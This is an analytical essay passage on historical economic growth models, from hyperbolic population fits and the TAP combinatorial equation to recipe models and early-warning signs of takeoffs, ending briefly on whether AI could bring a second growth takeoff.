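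Hanson reports an average error of 1.7 percent for his preferred curve and 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which goes to infinity in 2004. The comparison favors his curve because it has eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbola has two or three, and a more flexible curve nearly always fits better. His curve also implies a doubling time of about 14 years in 2000, shrinking to under 13 by 2020. World output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, by the figures Open Philanthropy gives, although these do not include De Long's allowance for quality.

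The third interpretation is that the pattern of growth changed once. Before 1500, growth followed no stable trend, and populations rose and fell under a low limit on how fast an economy could grow. Then, within a few centuries, something removed that limit. Garfinkel finds this more plausible than either a hyperbola or clean exponentials, but stresses how little anyone knows. He points out that farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants, through food, fodder and firewood, so they could not easily use much more energy per person. Coal removed this energy limit, but only in the nineteenth century, too late to explain why growth had sped up since 1500.

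### Garfinkel's objection and the replies

Garfinkel asked whether growth was already accelerating before the industrial revolution. Everyone agrees that growth was faster afterwards, so a test that includes the last two centuries can't distinguish hyperbolic growth from a single jump in the growth rate. If population had been constant until 1700 and then grown by a steady 2 percent a year, a regression over the whole period would still show larger populations growing faster.

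Garfinkel therefore used only data from 10,000 BC to 1700 to estimate *b*, where the population growth rate is proportional to population raised to the power *b*. Exponential growth has a *b* of 0, and Kremer's hyperbola has a *b* of 1. He found that *b* probably lies between −0.2 and 0.5. It became clearly positive only when he added data from about 1750 onwards. Giving longer intervals more weight made *b* positive earlier, but that result came mainly from a single data point, the growth between 10,000 and 5000 BC that accompanied the first farming, and disappeared without it.

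Archaeologists have more direct evidence from charcoal, bones and other remains that they can date by radiocarbon. More remains from a period suggest more people. In many regions the counts jump within a millennium or so, which researchers often attribute to the start of intensive farming, and then level off or fall. This looks more like bursts than steady acceleration. But the method assumes that people left comparable remains before and after they changed how they lived. Garfinkel puts the chance at about one in three that the counts are almost useless for answering this question.

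Roodman replied that the test was too strict, because growth accelerates towards a blow-up whenever *b* is above 0, not only when it is 1. Garfinkel agreed. Roodman's own estimate of 0.55 is just outside Garfinkel's range. That range includes both 0 and values of nearly 0.5, so it does not favour either side by much.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who also commented, objected to the regression for a different reason. He argued that growth is so noisy from year to year and century to century that it makes more sense to compare very long periods. Suppose the economy grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold in the previous ten thousand years, far more than anyone believes. Growth must therefore have sped up at some point before 1700.

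The conclusion again depends on the guess for the year 1. Christiano acknowledged that if the economy only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a believable hundredfold increase over the previous ten thousand years, and most of the evidence for acceleration disappears. He accepted that these figures are too poor to be strong evidence, but still preferred continuous acceleration because it requires fewer assumptions and because growth clearly did accelerate after 1500, when the data are better.

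Even after 1500, world population is a questionable measure of technology. China's population more than doubled in the eighteenth century, largely because potatoes and maize from the Americas grew on land too poor for rice or wheat. By one set of estimates that Garfinkel cites, Chinese income per person fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840. Kremer's regression treats population growth like this as the result of more inventors, but China's growth owed more to a single transfer of crops.

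Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth. That seems fair, as long as the ambiguity gets as much weight as the fit. The record cannot show whether the plateau before 1500 was flat, gently rising or interrupted by bursts, but it does show an acceleration after 1500 that took two or three centuries.

### What a gradual takeoff means for the combinatorial account

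Gradual acceleration is consistent with the idea that inventions multiply, because the calibrated TAP equation also takes off gradually. The equation fits the finding that English productivity was already growing in 1600 better than it fits the older view of sudden change around 1760.

The English figures are harder to fit to a single hyperbola. In any hyperbola, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the curve becomes infinite, so growth rates from two periods are enough to calculate that date. If productivity grew by 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800 and by 5 percent from 1810 to 1860, the date is around 1920. The simplest model's rates of 4 and 19 percent give a date in the early 1870s, but British growth did not explode at either time.

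A hyperbolic curve that blows up in the 2020s would need growth of about 1 percent a decade before 1600, 1.8 percent up to 1800 and 3 percent after 1810. The first rate is at the top of the range that Bouscasse and colleagues consider plausible and the last is at the bottom, so a single curve is just possible in their preferred model. It is not possible in the simplest model, where growth after 1810 was almost certainly at least 17 percent a decade. England's growth accelerated too sharply for a hyperbola that was still a century and a half from blowing up, which suggests either that the chance of successful invention rose after 1600 or that something later slowed the explosion.

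The model also has difficulty explaining why the acceleration began in one small region. The TAP equation has a single stock of goods for the whole world. If everyone could combine the same goods, productivity should have begun to rise in many places at about the same time. Koppl and colleagues could reply that each region had its own stock and its own luck. But then the model would have to explain England's stock, and fitting it to world output would be the wrong test.

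World output would also rise smoothly even if growth began abruptly in one region. Suppose a region with 2 percent of world output suddenly begins to grow by 2 percent a year, while everyone else continues at 0.1 percent. World growth rises from about 0.14 percent a year to 0.3 percent after a century, 1 percent after two and 1.7 percent after three. Christiano described this effect in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay. An abrupt break in one country and a slow combinatorial build-up across the world could produce almost the same global curve, so the hockey stick that Koppl and colleagues reproduce cannot show which happened. The English productivity series would be a better test of the equation, because it begins 350 years before growth does and its figures for those years don't rest on an assumed plateau.

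## Whether invention is limited by possible combinations or by people

The combinatorial and population theories can produce exactly the same curve. Suppose that only pairs of goods combine. *M* goods form *M*(*M* − 1)/2 pairs, or about *M*²/2 once there are many goods. If a fixed share of the pairs yields something new each year, the TAP equation in continuous time becomes

*dM/dt* = *c* × *M*², and so *M* = 1 / (*c* × (*T* − *t*)),

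where *c* is a constant and *T* the date of the blow-up. Kremer's equation for population was *dL/dt* = (*g*/*β*) × *L*², which is the same equation in other letters. In the first, the square comes from pairing goods with goods. In the second, it arises because more inventors raise the percentage growth rate, and that rate then applies to more people.

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, derive the hyperbola from the TAP equation and add a third mechanism by applying the pairs version to world population, reasoning that reproduction takes two people. This is hard to accept as biology, because a town with twice as many people has four times as many possible couples but only about twice as many actual ones. Yet their curve fits the population record, even though the model includes neither goods nor inventors.

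If combinations of every size can succeed, the rate of invention rises exponentially with the number of goods. Suppose there are 10 goods and the blow-up is 100 years away. In the pairs version, the number of goods doubles whenever the remaining time halves, so there are 20 after 50 years, 100 after 90 and 1,000 after 99. If combinations of every size are equally likely to succeed, each halving of the remaining time adds just one good, so there are 11 after 50 years, about 17 after 99, and about 30 with an hour to go. This curve has a flatter plateau and a far more abrupt final jump than the pairs version, and it looks nothing like the history of world output.

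Bellina and colleagues use a different version of the model for each set of data. They use combinations of every size for milestones in the history of the universe and of life, pairs for population, and the product of output and population for world output. For patents, they relate the number of patents to the number of technology codes the patent office uses, which turns the explosion into ordinary exponential growth. Because they have so much freedom to choose what combines with what, a good fit is weak evidence for the mechanism. Better evidence would come from a period in which possible combinations kept multiplying but the number of inventors did not.

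### When testing costs money

Combinations may also become so plentiful that their number no longer limits invention. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) compared invention to plant breeding at an agricultural research station, which crosses existing plants to get better ones. He argued that growth is ultimately limited by people's ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones, not by their ability to come up with them.

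*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay from New Things Under the Sun, illustrates the argument with an economy that starts with 100 ideas. People test each pair once, at a cost of a million dollars per pair, and 1 percent of the pairs work. The table continues the example, rounding each batch of successes down to a whole number.

| Round | Ideas | Untested pairs | Cost of testing them all |
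|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | $5 billion |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | $6 billion |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 | $11 billion |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 | $28 billion |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 | $128 billion |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1.6 million | $1.6 trillion |
| 6 | 17,591 | 153 million | $153 trillion |

The United States produced 21 trillion dollars of output in 2020. An economy of that size could pay for round 5 with less than a tenth of a year's income, but a full year's income would not cover round 6. From then on, the research budget determines how many new ideas appear.

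Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate Weitzman's equations in continuous time. If *H* new combinations appear and researchers spend *R* on testing them, the number of useful new ideas is

*H* × *π*(*R*/*H*),

where *π* is the chance of success, which rises with the money spent on each combination. When *H* is very large, each combination gets very little money, and its chance of success is roughly proportional to that amount. Doubling *H* then halves the chance for each combination, and the number of new ideas depends only on *R*.

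At that point growth becomes exponential. In the essay's example, finding a working idea takes a hundred tests, which cost 100 million dollars in total. If each idea adds 70 million dollars a year to output and 3 percent of output goes into testing, each existing idea pays for 0.021 of a new one every year. The stock of ideas then grows by 2.1 percent a year, regardless of how many combinations remain untested.

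Weitzman's theory therefore produces a plateau, an acceleration and then steady growth, which is closer to the historical record than an endless explosion. Growth stays steady only if the cost of a working idea stays the same. According to the essay, growth can stop if combining ideas becomes harder, and can become explosive if it becomes easier.

The takeoff is also less certain than in the TAP equation. In Tsur and Zemel's model, people choose how much to invest in research, and an economy with too little capital may stagnate because research never becomes worthwhile. Growth can also stop permanently if each pair of ideas is tested only once. If the economy in the table had started with 50 ideas instead of 100, it would have added 12 new ones, then 6, 3, 2 and 1, and stopped at 74. This cannot happen in the TAP equation, because every combination is tried again at each step. Reality is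 probably somewhere in between, since a combination that fails today may work once materials improve or prices change.

### The best of many recipes

Weitzman's model and the TAP equation both track the number of useful ideas. Charles Jones objects, in effect, that people mostly want the best one. A household with light bulbs gains little from also having candles. In his *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022; journal version 2023), an idea is a recipe that includes or leaves out each of *N* ingredients, so there are 2^*N* possible recipes. Each recipe's productivity is a random draw from a fixed distribution, and people use only the most productive recipe they have found.

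After *K* draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1 in *K*, whatever the distribution. How much better the record gets depends on the distribution's upper tail, which describes how quickly very good recipes become rare. The next table shows the level that a single recipe has a 1 in *K* chance of exceeding, which is a good guide to the best of *K* recipes. The table lists four distributions, from the thickest tail to the thinnest.

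| Ingredients | Recipes (*K*) | Lognormal | Exponential | Normal | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 22 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 117 | 13.9 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | about 1,150 | 27.7 | 7.0 | 3.4 |
| 80 | about 10^24 | about 27,000 | 55.5 | 10.2 | 4.0 |

If the number of ingredients grows by 2 percent a year, each row comes about 35 years after the one before. With the exponential distribution, productivity doubles from row to row, so it also grows by 2 percent a year. With the normal distribution, it eventually grows half as fast. Productivity grows steadily even though the number of recipes explodes, because finding a better recipe becomes harder at nearly the same pace.

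The outer columns show that this balance depends on the distribution. With the lognormal distribution, good recipes are common enough for growth to accelerate without limit. With the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for human lifespans, they are so rare that productivity rises by only about the same amount in each row. Jones identifies the class of distributions that gives steady growth. It includes several familiar ones, but nobody has measured the distribution that inventors face.

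In Jones's model, the number of ingredients grows steadily because researchers add new ones, following the same equation he used earlier for technology. He again assumes that *φ* is below 1, so growth fades once the number of researchers stops rising, even though nearly all possible recipes are still untried.

Jones's model assumes that researchers can evaluate an implausible number of recipes. Adding one ingredient to 40 others means judging another trillion of them. Jones responds that people can discard most bad combinations at once, such as the economist George Akerlof's "chicken ice cream", and that chess grandmasters find good moves without examining every line of play. Each new ingredient leads to only about 0.7 new records on average, so the number of ideas that deserve serious work stays manageable. The New Things Under the Sun essay notes that progress in Jones's model would slow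 down if every evaluation took resources. Weitzman makes the opposite assumption, that testing takes resources, and his model also produces steady growth.

Jones's model predicts that steady growth requires a rising number of successful ideas each year, which researchers can check against patents. With the exponential distribution in the table, a new record beats the old one by 1 unit on average. That is a 14 percent improvement when the best recipe stands at 6.9, but less than 2 percent when it stands at 55.5. An earlier model by the economist Samuel Kortum used a distribution with a much thicker tail, in which each record improves on the last by the same percentage on average, so a constant flow of ideas is enough for steady growth.

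Patents once seemed to support Kortum, since US inventors received about 40,000 of them in each of the years 1915, 1950 and 1985. But by 2019, inventors from all countries were receiving 390,000 US patents a year. Jones calculates that in Kortum's model the rise in patenting would have made economic growth eight times as fast. Changes in patent law explain some of the increase, so he also looks at breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones. Their number rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, although it was fairly stable from 1950 to 1980. Academic publications have grown by 3 to 4 percent a year since 1970. Together these measures suggest that there are more successful ideas than before and that each adds less, though none of the measures is good on its own.

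### When old inventions stop being useful

Combinations can also run short if inventions become obsolete. In *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014) asked how much forgetting would prevent a blow-up.

In their first version, old inventions fade slowly and never become entirely useless. An invention's usefulness falls with its age raised to the power *γ*. When *k* inventions combine at a time, the rate of invention is proportional to

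*N*^((1 − *γ*)*k*),

where *N* is the number of inventions so far. A blow-up follows if the exponent is above 1. With pairs and no ageing, the exponent is 2 and growth is hyperbolic. With pairs and a *γ* of 0.5, it is exactly 1 and growth is exponential. With groups of three and the same ageing, it is 1.5 and the blow-up returns. Forgetting of this kind stops an explosion only if inventors combine few things at a time.

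In the second version, an invention's usefulness falls exponentially. In Solé and colleagues' illustration, it halves with roughly every 350,000 later inventions, so the usable stock can never exceed the equivalent of 500,000 fresh inventions. That many inventions form a fixed number of pairs, which means the number of new inventions per year levels off and the total grows only linearly.

The blow-up disappears because an invention's age in this model is the number of inventions that came after it, not the number of years since it appeared. If inventions lost their use at a fixed rate per year, a large enough stock could still blow up. As invention sped up, more of the stock would be young, and new inventions would arrive faster than old ones faded. In the model, new inventions prevent this by pushing out old ones, as word processors did with typewriters.

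US patents provide some evidence against forgetting on that scale. Jones cites a study by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, which found that more than 80 percent of all technologies ever developed still appear in new patents. The older ones may contribute little, but inventors have not abandoned them. Linear growth also means a percentage growth rate that falls over time, so this version would need an explanation for why incomes kept growing at a steady rate.

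Solé and colleagues find that patents grew roughly exponentially during the industrial revolution, more slowly from then until the late twentieth century, and hyperbolically after about 1980. Their fitted curve goes to infinity in 2027. On that curve, the total number of patents would grow at about 5 percent a year in 2010 and 87 percent a year in 2026, but no such acceleration has happened. Bellina and colleagues, who also use US patents, describe the growth since 1900 as exponential.

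### The test since 1950

The demographic transition comes close to testing whether combinations or people limit invention, which the growth curve alone cannot do. The stock of goods kept growing after the transition, so the TAP equation, which does not include the number of inventors, predicts that growth keeps accelerating. Population models predict that the acceleration stops.

World output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1950, with no upward trend. The richest countries are a better guide to the pace of invention, because the world figure includes poor countries that grew by adopting existing technology. Growth has not sped up in the richest countries either. The New Things Under the Sun essay calls growth in output per person remarkably consistent over a hundred years, and Jones treats its stability in the twentieth century as a fact any model has to explain.

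The calibrated TAP equation does badly on this test. Suppose, as before, that each step is a year and that the model matches output in the mid-2010s. By a rough calculation that is not in the 2018 paper, output per person would then have grown by well under 1 percent a year in 1950. By 2015 it would have been growing by about 2.5 percent a year in the run that starts from 88 goods and by over 15 percent in the run that starts from 50. The run from 50 goods explodes around 2020, and the run from 88 explodes in the 2030s. Actual growth was already near its modern rate in the 1950s and has stayed there.

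The simplest population model also fails. Kremer's basic equation implies that technology should now be improving almost three times as fast as in 1960, because population has almost tripled. Weitzman's theory has a similar problem, because in Tsur and Zemel's version an economy with more workers grows permanently faster. The same rise in population would roughly double the growth rate, assuming labour has its usual two-thirds share in production and constant shares of income go to research and capital.

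The versions that survive are those in which each further percent of progress takes more effort than the last. Teng (2025) summarises two relevant studies in *Innovation through Recombination*. Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that research productivity, the progress obtained from a given research effort, had fallen sharply in semiconductors, agriculture and medical technology. Fort and colleagues found in 2025 that patents per researcher had risen but growth per patent had declined.

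Inventors are producing more patents each, but the economy gains less from each patent. If they were running out of combinations, one would expect them to produce fewer. Jones's thin tails imply this pattern, but it fits poorly with the calibrated TAP equation, in which every new good raises output by the same amount.

Teng's own study shows that combinations can remain plentiful. He broke patented anti-allergic drugs down into functional groups, the standard chemical building blocks that determine a molecule's properties. Between 1990 and 2010, 79 percent of new drugs combined known groups in new ways. Only 13 percent introduced a new group, and that share fell over time. In a model he fitted to these data, growth without recombination would be 80 percent lower at first and eventually stop.

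These results support Koppl and colleagues' belief that most invention is recombination, at least in one kind of medicine. They do not support an explosion, because growth in Teng's model is sustained but steady. Drugs with new groups drew a stronger response from the stock market and more citations from later patents, so counting new combinations overstates how much progress each one brings.

The population view fits the evidence since 1950 better, provided that ideas get harder to find. It also predicts that growth slows as population growth slows, but this is unconfirmed because American incomes have so far kept growing at about the same rate. The last 75 years are therefore stronger evidence against a TAP equation without inventors than for any particular population model.

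### How the combinatorial theorists could reply

*Explaining Technology* never claims that the TAP equation will hold forever. Bellina and colleagues quote its statement that a blow-up "would be a regime change". On this view, steady growth shows that the economy has entered a new regime.

But nothing in the equation causes the change. Bellina and colleagues point out that models without limiting factors cannot predict a slowdown, so the date of the blow-up is almost no help in predicting when one will come. The change would also have had to come early. In the run that starts with 88 goods, about half of the increase in goods between AD 1 and 2015 comes after 1950. If a different process was at work by then, the theory doesn't apply to the decades with the best data, which account for much of its fit to world output.

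A second reply is that output statistics undercount variety. Statisticians struggle to value new goods, so true growth may have accelerated unnoticed. Suppose true growth in income per person had risen evenly from 2 percent in 1950 to 4 percent in 2024, while the official rate stayed at 2 percent. The official figures would understate the total gain by a factor of about two. De Long's series already allows for a factor of four since 1800, so an error of that size is conceivable.

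A hidden explosion is much less plausible, because the measurement error would have to grow without limit. This reply also weakens the case for the theory, whose best-known evidence is its fit to output. If output is a poor measure of variety after 1950, there is little reason to trust it for earlier centuries, when the data were worse.

The most promising reply is to add inventors to the equation. In *The TAP equation* (2023), Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues propose a "logistic" version, in which the number of inventors limits how many inventions people can generate and test. The name comes from population biology, where the logistic equation describes growth that slows as animals compete for food. Cortês and colleagues ask whether such a limit would moderate the later stages of the explosion, but they leave the equation itself for future work.

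One simple form, which is not theirs, shows what such a limit could do. Let *S* be the number of plausible combinations and *Q* the number that one person can test in a year. With *L* people,

*dM/dt* = *P* × *S* × *QL* / (*S* + *QL*).

While combinations are scarce, *S* is much smaller than *QL*, and the equation reduces to the original TAP equation. Once they are plentiful, the number of new goods per year approaches *P* × *QL*, and further combinations make no difference. Combinations would still drive the takeoff, but the number of people would limit the rate of invention afterwards.

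With a constant population, this version adds the same number of goods every year, so the percentage growth rate falls towards zero. If population grows by 1 percent a year, the number of goods eventually grows at that rate too, and in Koppl and colleagues' production function output per person then grows by 1.5 percent. That is not far from the modern rate, but the result depends on *Q*, the number of combinations that one person can test. If *Q* is large, the number of people begins to limit invention only after the takeoff. If it is small, people were the main limit long before the industrial revolution, and the combinatorial account of the takeoff becomes a version of Kremer's.

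## How much warning each model gives before a takeoff

If combinations of goods produced the industrial revolution, people living before it might have had no way to see it coming. Cortês and colleagues conclude that the blow-up of the TAP equation is sudden, that nothing earlier in the curve foreshadows it, and that its timing is "essentially impossible to predict in advance". They also fear that, if combinations drive economic growth and growth drives the overuse of the planet, an environmental catastrophe could arrive just as abruptly and threaten the human species within decades.

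People may fail to predict a takeoff because the curve shows no sign of it, or because the sign is too faint to see among ordinary ups and downs. Even if they see the sign clearly, they may not know the numbers they need to work out when the takeoff will happen.

### Exponential growth that hides the combinations

The claim is most convincing for a variant that Cortês and colleagues call the two-scale TAP equation. Here people improve single goods far more often than they combine several:

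*M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ + α₁·*M*ₜ + α·[ C(*M*ₜ, 2) + C(*M*ₜ, 3) + … ]

The parameter α₁ is the chance that a given good leads to an improved version in one step, and α is the much smaller chance that a given group of two or more goods yields something new. The paper's examples of the first process include a spinning toy redesigned only to fix a fault in the previous model. Dogs also evolve this way, through mutation and breeding with other dogs rather than by merging their genome with that of an unrelated species.

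The α₁ term alone gives exponential growth. The sum in brackets equals 2^*M* − *M* − 1, so each new good roughly doubles it. In the paper's example, α₁ is 0.01 and α is one in a million. With 10 goods, improvements add 0.1 of a good per step and combinations add 0.001. With 20 goods, improvements add 0.2 and combinations add more than one. Cortês and colleagues put the blow-up at around step 210 and say the exponential phase gives essentially no warning of it.

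These figures come from iterating the equation from two goods and are not in the paper. The explosion comes at about step 219. Growth reaches 1 percent above its trend (1.01 percent a step instead of 1) 58 steps before the explosion, 10 percent above it (1.1 percent a step) 27 steps before, and twice the trend only 9 steps before. The number of goods gives even less warning than the growth rate, because with 27 steps left it is only about 1 percent above the exponential curve.

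So there is a very faint sign. Suppose each step is a year and growth varies randomly by 2 percentage points from year to year. Even someone who knew the trend exactly would not see recent growth rise clearly above it, by two standard errors, until about three years before the explosion. If growth varied by only half a point, the warning would come about eleven years before.

The transition is this abrupt because, in the example, groups of every size are equally likely to succeed. If only small groups can combine, the number of combinations rises less steeply and the acceleration takes longer. The next table, also calculated separately from the paper, shows how many steps remain when growth reaches a given level. α₁ is still 1 percent, and the first two rows use continuous time.

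| Goods that combine | Steps left when growth is 1% above trend | 10% above trend | Twice the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 462 | 240 | 69 |
| Groups of four | 154 | 80 | 23 |
| Groups of any size | 58 | 27 | 9 |

The first two rows do not depend on how rare successful combinations are. Koppl and colleagues allow groups of up to four in their calibration, so a long exponential phase with a last-minute explosion does not describe their account of the industrial revolution well. With groups of four and yearly steps, the growth rate would be 10 percent above trend eighty years before the takeoff, but a rise from 1 to 1.1 percent would be hard to detect.

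### Growth that speeds up from the start

The ordinary TAP equation has no exponential phase to hide the combinations, and growth accelerates from the first step. The example from Steel and colleagues, which starts with 10 goods, shows how slowly this can happen. Their formula for the rate of invention gives these figures:

| Goods | Growth per step | Expected steps left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05% | 242 |
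| 30 | 1.16% | 138 |
| 100 | 1.70% | 47 |
| 135 | 2.10% | 31 |
| 192 | 3.0% | 16 |
| 268 | 5.0% | 7 |

The growth rate takes 211 of the 242 steps to double, and for most of that time random variation would hide the change. Only 20 inventions appear as the number of goods grows from 10 to 30, so a measurement of growth over that period would be uncertain by about a quarter, while the true rate rises by only a tenth. An observer who counted every good could compare growth in this period with growth from 100 to 135 goods. The difference would be about two standard errors, just enough to show that growth had sped up, with about 31 steps left.

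Someone who knew the equation and its parameters could predict the date of the explosion at the outset, with a standard deviation of only about 5 percent. Once there were 135 goods, they could predict that the explosion was 31 steps away, with a standard deviation of just over 2 steps.

Cortês and colleagues give formulas for the blow-up time. One of their arguments implies that if groups of every size have the same chance of success, each new good at least halves the wait for the next. So if the next good takes 100 steps to appear, the explosion should come within about 200 steps.

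Someone who knew the parameters could therefore predict the timing, but nobody knows them for a real economy. Small errors in the parameters can also change the predicted timing greatly. In another of Cortês and colleagues' examples, an economy that starts with two goods explodes after 85 steps if it never loses any. If it loses 0.49 percent of its goods per step, the explosion takes 327 steps, and at 0.4999 percent it takes 686. At exactly 0.5 percent, losses balance inventions and the explosion never happens.

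The explosion date is less sensitive in the two-scale example. Making successful combinations ten times rarer delays the explosion by slightly less than 20 steps, because three or four extra goods make up for the lower chance. Someone sure of the theory could therefore get close to the right date with only a rough value for α. But at step 150 the data would fit either value about equally well, and would also fit an α of zero, which means exponential growth forever.

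### A straight line to the wrong date

Hyperbolic growth gives a much longer warning. When the growth rate is proportional to size, the number of years left before the blow-up is 100 divided by the percentage growth rate. If groups of four goods drive growth, the remaining time is a third as long at the same growth rate.

The date is also easy to find on a graph. The hyperbola *x* = 100 / (100 − *t*) passes through 1, 1.33, 2 and 4 in years 0, 25, 50 and 75. The reciprocals, 1/*x*, are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. They lie on a straight line that, when extended with a ruler, reaches zero in year 100.

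The reciprocal of world population seemed to follow such a line for a time. Population was 3.0 billion in 1960 and about 4.5 billion in 1980, with reciprocals of 0.33 and 0.22. A line through these two points falls to 0.11 in 2000 and reaches zero in 2020. The actual reciprocal was about 0.16 in 2000 and 0.13 in 2020.

The signal was clear, but von Foerster's formula could not account for the demographic transition. The population did not fall below the formula's prediction until about 25 years after the population growth rate peaked. A lasting change in growth can therefore take decades to become obvious in a total, and anyone watching total output for signs of a takeoff would face the same delay.

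### Warning signs of tipping points

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for warning signs that work even when nobody knows the equations. The best-known is critical slowing down. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push. As the bowl gets shallower, the marble takes longer to return, and random pushes carry it further. Troude, Lera and colleagues (2024), in *Illusions of Criticality*, describe the standard version with the equation

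*dx/dt* = *λ*(*x* − *x**) + random shocks,

where *x** is the resting state and *λ* is negative. The recovery time is 1 divided by the size of *λ*. If *λ* changes from −0.5 to −0.05 per year, recovery takes 20 years instead of 2, the variance of *x* rises tenfold, and the correlation between one year and the next rises from 0.61 to 0.95. When *λ* reaches zero, the resting state is no longer stable.

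These signs have appeared in controlled experiments. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes rising variance and correlation in laboratory yeast close to collapse. Researchers also found warning signs in a lake that they had pushed towards a sudden change by adding a predator, using a neighbouring lake for comparison.

The TAP equation has no equivalent of the bowl. If goods are never lost, nothing brings their number back down after a lucky run of inventions. If they can be lost, there is a balance point, but it is unstable, so a stock slightly above it grows and one slightly below it shrinks. Shocks get larger instead of fading. On a hyperbola, a 1 percent head start becomes an 11 percent lead by the time the quantity has grown tenfold.

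A closer parallel is what ecologists call a long transient. *Nonequilibrium Transient Centers in Continuous-Time Systems* (2026) uses the term for a long period of slow change that eventually ends. Boettiger and colleagues would not expect critical slowing down before a shift of this kind. *Analysis of long-term transients and detection of early warning signs* (2021) studies a three-species model in which the population can change suddenly while the environment stays constant. It reports that warnings of an outbreak are very hard to find in the population figures, although a close analysis of the equations produced one.

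Income in a Malthusian economy, on the other hand, has a resting state as long as population growth can cancel technological progress. If population growth rises with income only up to a point, as Kremer assumed, it can cancel progress only up to some rate, such as the 1 percent a year in the earlier example. When progress is faster than that, income has no resting state and takes off. Critical slowing down should give warning of this kind of threshold.

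In practice, the sign would be weak. Near such a threshold, the speed of recovery falls in proportion to the square root of the remaining distance. *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann 2026) mentions this standard result. As a rough illustration that is not in any of these papers, suppose the rule holds all the way from zero technological progress to the limit. At 0.2 percent a year, roughly the English rate between 1600 and 1800, recovery would be only about a tenth slower than with no progress. At 0.75 percent, three-quarters of the limit, it would still be half as fast as with no progress.

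Nobody could have measured whether recoveries were getting slower, because that would take several recoveries and the English record up to 1630 contains about one full one, which followed the Black Death. Lohmann also points out that these warning signs appear before a threshold when a system closely follows a slowly changing resting state. Population takes generations to adjust, but British technology sped up within decades.

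The standard warning signs can also be false alarms. Troude and colleagues show that a stable system can produce all of them if its parts affect one another very unequally, because small shocks then build up for a while before they fade. In an example from *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (Chekroun and Lucarini, 2026), the variance rises about a thousandfold and the correlation between successive observations reaches 0.9997, although the underlying recovery rates never change. Troude and colleagues include financial markets among the systems with such unequal effects, so larger price swings would be poor evidence of an approaching takeoff.

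### Bursts without a blow-up

People can also mistake a run of rapid progress for the start of a takeoff. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) analysed 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine fields, from superconducting materials and protein structures to programming contests and Formula 1. In all nine, records came in bursts separated by long periods without any. The longer a field had gone without a record, the longer the next one usually took to come.

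This pattern appears in a model in which inventors sometimes start from scratch, but otherwise take the best existing solution and try to improve one component. After each success they move on to another component, which may be easy to improve, so one record often leads quickly to others. In the short run, the model predicts that if 100 attempts have passed since the last record, there is about an even chance that the next will take at least 100 more.

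The number of records rises roughly with *n* / ln *n*, where *n* is the number of attempts. Going from a thousand attempts to a million multiplies the number of records by about 500. It would multiply them by 1,000 if every attempt had the same chance of setting a record, and only by two if inventors drew at random from a fixed distribution. Progress per attempt therefore slows gradually, with bursts along the way but no blow-up.

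This is good evidence that a burst in one field does not mean a takeoff is coming. It is weaker evidence against the combinatorial theory, because Yin and Wang count attempts rather than years and study tasks with a fixed measure of success. Progress per year could still accelerate if people made more attempts each year, or if inventions kept creating new tasks.

### What people noticed at the time

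The leading British economists did not predict the takeoff, though they lived through its early decades. Adam Smith began *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a pin factory, where the gains came from dividing up the work, not from a new source of power. James Watt had been an instrument maker at Glasgow University while Smith taught there, but steam engines and cotton machinery play little part in the book. Smith thought a country could eventually become as rich as its soil, climate and location allowed, and would then stop growing.

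Smith had no annual growth figures, but he did notice that England had become richer since 1660. He complained that hardly five years went by without some book or pamphlet claiming that the nation's wealth was fast declining. Such a dispute is not surprising when growth is slow. Broadberry and his co-authors estimate that annual growth rose from 0.16 to 0.48 percent around 1700. If growth varies randomly by 2 percentage points a year, even someone who already knew the earlier rate would need about 150 years of annual figures to be reasonably sure of that rise.

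Thomas Malthus published his essay on population in 1798, after several decades of slightly falling real wages. His theory fitted what had happened in his lifetime, but it would soon stop fitting. David Ricardo argued in 1817 that a growing population would have to farm poorer land, which would make food more expensive and reduce profits until investment stopped. In 1821 he added a chapter to his book on whether the new machines harmed workers, but he did not expect them to raise living standards for generations to come.

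Other observers were more impressed by the changes in industry. Patrick Colquhoun, a London magistrate who compiled statistics on the British Empire, wrote in 1814 that the progress of manufacturing over the previous thirty years astonished him. The French economist Adolphe Blanqui used the term "industrial revolution" in 1837, and Arnold Toynbee's lectures, published in 1884, made it common in English. People recognised the change in machinery within a few decades, but economists did not begin to measure income growth systematically until the twentieth century.

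Bouscasse and colleagues needed later data to trace English productivity growth back to the seventeenth century. An economist in 1700 with perfect records of wages and population would have seen several decades of modest improvement, much like earlier bursts elsewhere that had not led to an industrial revolution.

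## Whether AI could bring another takeoff, and how suddenly

Economists have far better data than anyone had in 1700, so they can ask in advance whether AI will change growth as much as machine industry did. In a second takeoff, annual growth would jump from about 2 percent to something like 20 or 30 percent, the kind of growth Roodman's equation projects for the 2040s. Koppl and colleagues cite evidence for a singularity around 2050, but they also recall the failure of von Foerster's forecast. They decline to predict a second takeoff and keep to "the relatively easy task of explaining the past".

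### What the TAP equation implies

A run of the TAP equation explodes only once. If the industrial revolution was that explosion, the equation predicts no second one. Under the equation, a takeoff driven by AI is possible only if the industrial revolution was the early part of a curve that is still rising, or if AI changes the numbers in the equation.

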